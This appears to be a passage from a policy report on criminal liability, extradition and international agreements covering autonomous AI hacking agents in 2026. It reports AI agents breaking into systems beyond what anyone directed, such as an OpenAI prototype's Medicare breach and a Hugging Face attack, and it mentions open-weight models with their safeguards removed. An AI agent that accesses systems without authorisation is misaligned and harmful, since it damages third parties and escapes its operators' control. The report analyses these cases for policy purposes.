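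The Ninth Circuit appeals court touched on the question in August 2026. Amazon had sued Perplexity, whose AI browser shops on Amazon for its users, and a lower court had ordered Perplexity to stop. The Ninth Circuit rejected that order. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) reports that, in the court's view, a person and not the agent does the "accessing" under the CFAA. When a user tells an agent to buy toilet paper, the user and the browser's maker are both candidates for that person. In the Hugging Face attack, it is hard to name any candidate because nobody chose the target.

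Prosecutors might be able to rely on recklessness instead. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) points to a part of the CFAA that covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and recklessly causes damage. The firm suggests this could apply to running a powerful hacking model with its safeguards off and some connection to the internet. Michael Zweiback, a former federal prosecutor quoted in Jamaica Gleaner's *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026), also thinks the Justice Department has laws it could use against reckless testing.

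The weakness in this argument is that recklessness is enough only for the damage, and the access must still be intentional. Two cases that Ballard Spahr cites have the same limit. Robert Morris, who released a worm that crashed much of the early internet in 1988, intended it to enter other people's computers, though he did not mean to cause the damage. In 2021 a court let a driver's claim against Porsche go ahead over a remote update that the company had chosen to send and that allegedly damaged his car.

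Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer quoted by Johnson, argues that after several such incidents a company can no longer say it didn't know what its agents might do. That is true, but knowing that an agent might break in is different from intending it to. The doctrine of wilful blindness comes closer to covering these cases, as the law firm Alston & Bird notes on Mondaq, because a defendant who deliberately avoids confirming a suspicion can count as knowing. A company that turned off its monitoring to avoid learning of break-ins would therefore take a real risk that a careless company with its monitoring on would not.

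The CFAA therefore probably does not cover most of the accidents so far. It does cover a criminal who picks a victim and uses ARTEX to attack it, because he intends the access even if software carries out every step. An executive order of June 2026, quoted in Mondaq's *AI Authentication Management*, directs the attorney general to prioritize such cases. FBI director Kash Patel told Congress that the bureau should pursue people who build models to commit crimes, not those whose lawful product a criminal has altered, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* (2026).

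### Punishing carelessness

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to close the gap with the AI Agent Accountability Act. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would make operators liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. It would make developers liable for failing to install reasonable safeguards if they knew, or had reason to know, that the agent could hack.

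Leading developers test their models for hacking ability and publish the scores, so they could hardly deny knowing what the models can do. Any trial would be about whether the safeguards were reasonable. That question would be especially awkward for a company that publishes model weights, since it knows that users can remove the safeguards.

After the Medicare breach, an Australian government review suggested a "failure to prevent" offence. It would apply to a company that develops an AI model which engages in harmful conduct, if the company did not take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. The government has accepted the review's advice to consider changing the criminal law, but it has not promised to create this offence. According to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, Prime Minister Albanese spoke only of reform for "serious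 misconduct". Information Age reports that the federal police had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation into OpenAI.

Australian bribery law provides a precedent for this idea. Under a rule in force since 2024, a company commits a crime if someone acting for it bribes a foreign official, unless the company proves that it had adequate procedures to prevent this. Prosecutors don't have to show that a manager approved the bribe. If a similar offence applied to the Medicare breach, OpenAI's liability would depend on whether it should have kept a prototype away from real websites or watched it more closely.

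The suggested wording refers to a model that engages in harmful conduct, but does not specify whether a human must have ordered the conduct. If an attacker uses Kimi K3 to break into a hospital, Australia could argue that Moonshot, which developed the model, failed to take reasonable steps by publishing the weights. A narrower version would cover only models that the company was running at the time. It would apply to the Medicare breach but not to open-weight developers.

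### The effect on security research

Vague hacking laws can discourage people who look for flaws to fix them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation complains in *Rebooting the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* (2025) that the CFAA criminalizes access "without authorization" but never defines the term. Casey Ellis, who founded the security company Bugcrowd, told Security Magazine that such laws have a chilling effect on good-faith researchers.

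In Germany, the main developer of KisMAC, a program for testing wireless networks, stopped working on it in 2007 because of section 202c, and others continued it abroad. The 2009 decision greatly reduced that risk for toolmakers, but researchers can still be convicted of the ordinary hacking offence. In 2024 a German court fined a programmer €3,000 after he found a password in a company's software, used it to look at a database and reported that customers' data was exposed.

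Since 2022, the US Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. This helps researchers, but a later administration can withdraw the policy, and companies can still sue.

Autonomous tools add a risk that these protections were not designed for. A tester may have permission to attack one client's network, but her AI agent may also enter a supplier's. Current law would usually protect her because she did not intend this, but under the Hawley-Murphy bill she could be liable if prosecutors proved recklessness, and nobody yet knows what counts as careful use of such a tool.

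### Getting hold of a suspect

Extradition usually requires that the act be a crime in both countries, so a suspect can avoid it in a country that has not outlawed the act. In 2000 the ILOVEYOU worm spread around the world from the Philippines, where prosecutors had to drop the case against its author because the country then had no law against writing or releasing it. The cybercrime conventions are meant to prevent this by having members adopt matching offences. But members can opt out of the offence covering hacking tools, so someone who only wrote a program may still avoid extradition.

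Russia's constitution forbids extraditing Russian citizens, and Chinese law has a similar ban. Both conventions say that a country refusing on this ground must, if asked, pass the case to its own prosecutors, who can decide not to act. Russia has mostly tolerated hackers who leave Russian victims alone. It did arrest members of the ransomware group REvil in January 2022 after American requests, weeks before its invasion of Ukraine ended most cooperation. Friendly countries sometimes refuse extradition too. In 2018 the English High Court blocked the extradition of Lauri Love, whom the United States accused of hacking its government agencies, partly because of the risk to his health.

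Police therefore often wait for a suspect to travel, so charges can make foreign trips risky for someone who can't be arrested at home. Roman Seleznev, a Russian who stole and sold credit card numbers, was on holiday in the Maldives in 2014 when local authorities handed him to American agents. An American court sentenced him to 27 years in prison, and he served about ten before going home in a prisoner exchange in August 2024. In July 2025 Italian police arrested Xu Zewei when he flew to Milan. American prosecutors accuse him of hacking for Chinese state security.

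Getting evidence from abroad is another obstacle. The usual route is a formal request from one government to another, and a White House review group found in 2013 that the United States took about ten months on average to answer one. Police can ask for data to be preserved in the meantime, but only if they know where it is. Under newer agreements, British and Australian police can send orders for many records directly to American companies, though not to investigate Americans. Police could probably use these agreements to get a suspect's conversations with a hosted model. But an attacker who runs an open-weight model on a rented server can delete everything afterwards, possibly before the victim notices the attack.

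### How often hackers are caught

There are no good figures on how often hackers are prosecuted, because many victims never report an attack and countries count cases differently. The best-known estimate, from the American think tank Third Way in 2018, is about three arrests for every 1,000 incidents reported to the FBI. Many of those incidents were online fraud rather than hacking, so the estimate is only a rough guide to how often hackers are arrested.

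With a 0.3% chance of arrest per incident, only a penalty equivalent to about $17 million would deter an attacker who expects to make $50,000. Most criminals attack more than once, however, which raises their overall chance of being caught. If each attack carried an independent 0.3% risk of arrest, someone who attacked 200 organisations would have a 45% chance of being caught. In reality the risk varies widely. A hacker in Ohio may face far more than 0.3% each time, while one who never leaves Russia may face almost none even after thousands of attacks.

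Autonomous tools will probably lower the arrest rate per incident, since police still need people to investigate. If each criminal carries out ten times as many attacks and arrests stay constant, the rate falls tenfold, to 0.03%. Each arrest would then stop ten times as many attacks, so pursuing the few operators police can reach would be more worthwhile.

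## Agreements between states

Most of the suspects, servers and developers that a national rule misses are within another government's reach. Governments acting together could therefore do things that none of them can do alone, provided the governments with that reach take part.

### How many outsiders it takes

An agreement among most suppliers of a physical good helps even if a few stay out. If nine of the ten countries that make a machine refuse to sell it to a certain buyer, he has to go to the tenth, whose factories can make only a limited number and may charge him more. But software can be copied at almost no cost, so a single AI developer in the tenth country could supply everyone by publishing its model's weights once.

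The number of capable producers therefore matters a great deal. If they decide independently,

*chance that nobody publishes = (chance that one producer holds back)^(number of producers).*

Suppose each producer has a 95% chance of holding back a dangerous model. With 5 producers, the chance that all of them do is about 77%, and with 20 it is about 36%. With 587, the number of organisations that supplied encryption in 2016, it would be practically zero. Agent frameworks, like encryption, have many producers, while the number of producers of the largest models is closer to 5.

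An agreement to restrict models that leaves out some countries delays attackers until the best developer outside it catches up. The leading open-weight developers are Chinese, so if every country except China stopped publishing strong models, attackers would still be only 4 to 7 months behind. If China joined, attackers would have to wait for a developer in another non-member country to catch up. China's membership would therefore delay attackers more than that of dozens of countries without a leading developer.

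Agreements that only some states join work better for things that nobody can copy, such as chips. On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine partners, including Japan, South Korea and Israel, signed a declaration on protecting the supply chains behind AI. News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reports that they will set up working groups on supply chains and security. A group like this includes enough of the chip industry to make it harder for outsiders to train AI models, though it could do little to stop an attacker with two rented servers.

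Agreements also last longer when states gain nothing by cheating. Most governments arrest people who forge foreign banknotes, even without inspectors to enforce it, because forgery hurts every government.

### Wassenaar since 2022

The Wassenaar Arrangement, which produced the entries on intrusion software, now has 42 members. They include Russia and Ukraine but not China or Israel. Any member can block a change to the control lists.

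Since invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia has blocked most proposals for new controls, although members have agreed on some minor updates. The other members have no procedure for expelling it. Existing controls remain in force because removing them would also require consensus, but a new control on autonomous hacking tools would need Russia's approval.

Like-minded members have responded with parallel lists. From 2023 several, including Spain, France, Britain and Canada, separately added similar controls on quantum computers and other advanced technology to their national laws. In September 2024 BIS did the same, and created a licence exception for exports to countries with matching controls. A year later the European Commission expanded the EU's list to include items that Wassenaar had failed to adopt.

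Adopting matching export control lists avoids Russia's veto and rewards countries for joining. The method suits quantum computers because the countries that have done this make most of the equipment. The same countries could also list autonomous hacking tools, but Moonshot and Z.ai would not need a licence from any of them to publish a model in China.

### The Pall Mall Process

Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process in London in February 2024 to address commercial hacking tools. It covers spyware, hacking for hire and the trade in exploits, and its talks include companies and campaigners as well as governments.

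In April 2025 more than 20 states backed the Pall Mall Process's voluntary Code of Practice, including Germany, Japan, Ghana, and two countries that had had spyware scandals, Greece and Poland. The United States was not on the first list, but the State Department said later that month that it would sign. Russia, China and Israel, the home of NSO and Candiru, did not sign.

Under the code, governments promise to use measures such as export controls against irresponsible sellers. As customers themselves, they also promise to have clear legal limits on their own use of the tools and independent oversight of it. Britain and France then began work on guidelines for the companies that make and sell the tools.

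The promises about buying may matter most, because governments are the spyware industry's main customers. But the code leaves each government to judge its own purchases. In August 2025 the US immigration agency, ICE, revived a $2 million contract with Paragon, a company whose spyware had been used against journalists in Italy. A government can buy from such a company and still say it follows the code. The code also gives governments no leverage over a free tool such as ARTEX.

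### Governments want these tools too

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, urged the UN Security Council to seek narrow agreements that every country could support. His example, reported in Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), was a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Agreement on hacking would be much harder to reach, because nearly every state has renounced biological weapons by treaty, while many use hacking to spy on one another and intend to continue.

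Intelligence agencies benefit from unfixed software flaws. The NSA kept a serious flaw in Windows secret for its own use until somebody stole its exploit and published it in 2017. North Korean hackers built the exploit into WannaCry, a worm that disrupted at least a third of England's hospital trusts. In China, rules in force since 2021 require companies to report new flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days, which could let state hackers learn of them early.

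Governments are unlikely to accept an agreement that opens their own hacking tools to inspection. In 2015, experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed that states should try to prevent the spread of malicious software tools and should not knowingly let attackers use their territory. The UN General Assembly endorsed these norms, but they are not binding, and any government can say that its own tools are not malicious.

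An agreement could avoid this problem by exempting governments and covering only criminals. That distinction is hard to apply to a state-aligned group such as Storm-0940. Such an agreement also wouldn't address theft from governments, which is how WannaCry's developers got their exploit.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, French President Macron hosted about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, mostly by video, and published a declaration, the Paris Call. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway as signatories, along with ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dated a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. By 23 November, Macron counted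 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed the call by the day after the meeting. The early lists of signatories also lack Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek, the companies whose models attackers have been choosing.

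Signatories promise to develop common methods for testing advanced models, publish non-sensitive findings, and share warnings about serious incidents. Developers promise to be able to shut down models "within their control", which excludes any model whose weights they have published. On open weights, they only acknowledge that people can remove safeguards and that the risk needs addressing. Hugging Face, which hosts thousands of models with their refusals removed, could sign without taking any of them down.

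The declaration has no inspectors, deadlines or penalties. Developers agree to support independent testing "where appropriate". The French and Dutch versions list verification of compliance among the urgent priorities, but the Canadian version does not.

Macron wants to make market access conditional on accepting the declaration's principles. That would turn a promise into something more like the EU's AI Act, and it would share the Act's weakness against developers who do not need the market.

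### The US-China channel

In September 2026, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name. VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng* reports that neither government said what counted as an incident, how the channel would work or which agency would run it.

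In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, thinks an AI agent breaking into systems in either country would be a likely trigger for using the channel. He points out that both governments would first need to make their companies report such incidents. OpenAI took 84 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach. If the victim had been a Chinese ministry, a hotline between governments would have been no use until OpenAI told Washington.

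Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the meeting, he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Without a text, outsiders cannot tell what would break it.

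### A UN framework within a year

At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. The summit's organisers wanted common principles and methods that countries could adapt to their own systems, rather than a treaty or binding rules, according to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that Guterres told the Security Council the next day that governments should agree on minimum standards for the most advanced models and on ways to verify the risks.

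Finland and Norway had already made a more ambitious proposal in September. They asked UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI passes certain capability levels. Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) lists endorsements from leaders and senior officials of countries including Australia, Germany, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates.

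The American government is strongly opposed. Trump told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI, and his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the UN should stick to sharing best practices, according to The Business Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. The General Assembly could adopt a framework over American objections, but could not make the United States follow it. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue most of this.

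A modest framework could still help defenders. Rich countries have about 500 incident response teams, while low-income countries have six, according to a UN official cited by Mediafax. Training more teams would not require the agreement of any country that develops advanced models.

| Arrangement | What it commits anyone to do | How anyone could check |
|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar | Put listed items under national control, but decide each licence alone | Members report some sales and refusals to one another |
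| Pall Mall code | Regulate sellers and limit the government's own use; voluntary | Mostly through journalists, researchers and courts |
| Paris Call | Develop shared tests, report incidents and be able to shut down hosted models; voluntary | Outside testing where the developer accepts it |
| US-China channel | Hold talks and set up a way to report incidents | Neither side can easily see what the other leaves out |
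| UN framework | Nothing yet | Independent oversight, if governments agree to it |

### Could the United States and China enforce anything together?

The Chinese and American governments have some of the same enemies. In November 2023 criminals used ransomware against the New York arm of ICBC, China's largest bank, and disrupted its trading in US government bonds. China said its draft export controls were a response to the threat from such non-state attackers, and American officials could have given much the same reason.

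In 2015 Presidents Xi and Obama agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets through hacking to help its own companies. FireEye, an American security company, found the next year that break-ins by Chinese groups had fallen sharply, though the fall had begun more than a year before the deal. By 2018 a senior NSA official was accusing China of breaking the agreement. The agreement had no inspectors, so the evidence for both the decline and the alleged violations came from people who investigated the attacks.

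Rivalry gives the United States and China reasons to withhold help from each other. On 8 September 2026, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of copying American models by distillation, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. China called the accusation groundless. Trump has said he does not want to share AI advances while the United States is ahead. At the Security Council, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, urged countries to promote open-source models, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI Leaders Urge UN For Global Safeguards* (2026). Under a joint limit on publishing weights, China would give up one of its main ways of winning users abroad, while the leading American companies would lose much less because they mostly keep their weights secret.

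That makes an agreement on models unlikely soon, but an agreement to act against criminals' servers would require less of both governments. About 88% of the exposed ARTEX servers that Censys counted were in the United States, mainland China or Hong Kong. Each government could give the other the addresses of servers that had attacked its citizens and ask to have them disconnected.

Either side could check the result within days by scanning for the servers again, without seeing anyone's model weights or secret tools. Operators would move some of their servers to other countries, and both governments would probably ignore requests about servers that their own hackers use.
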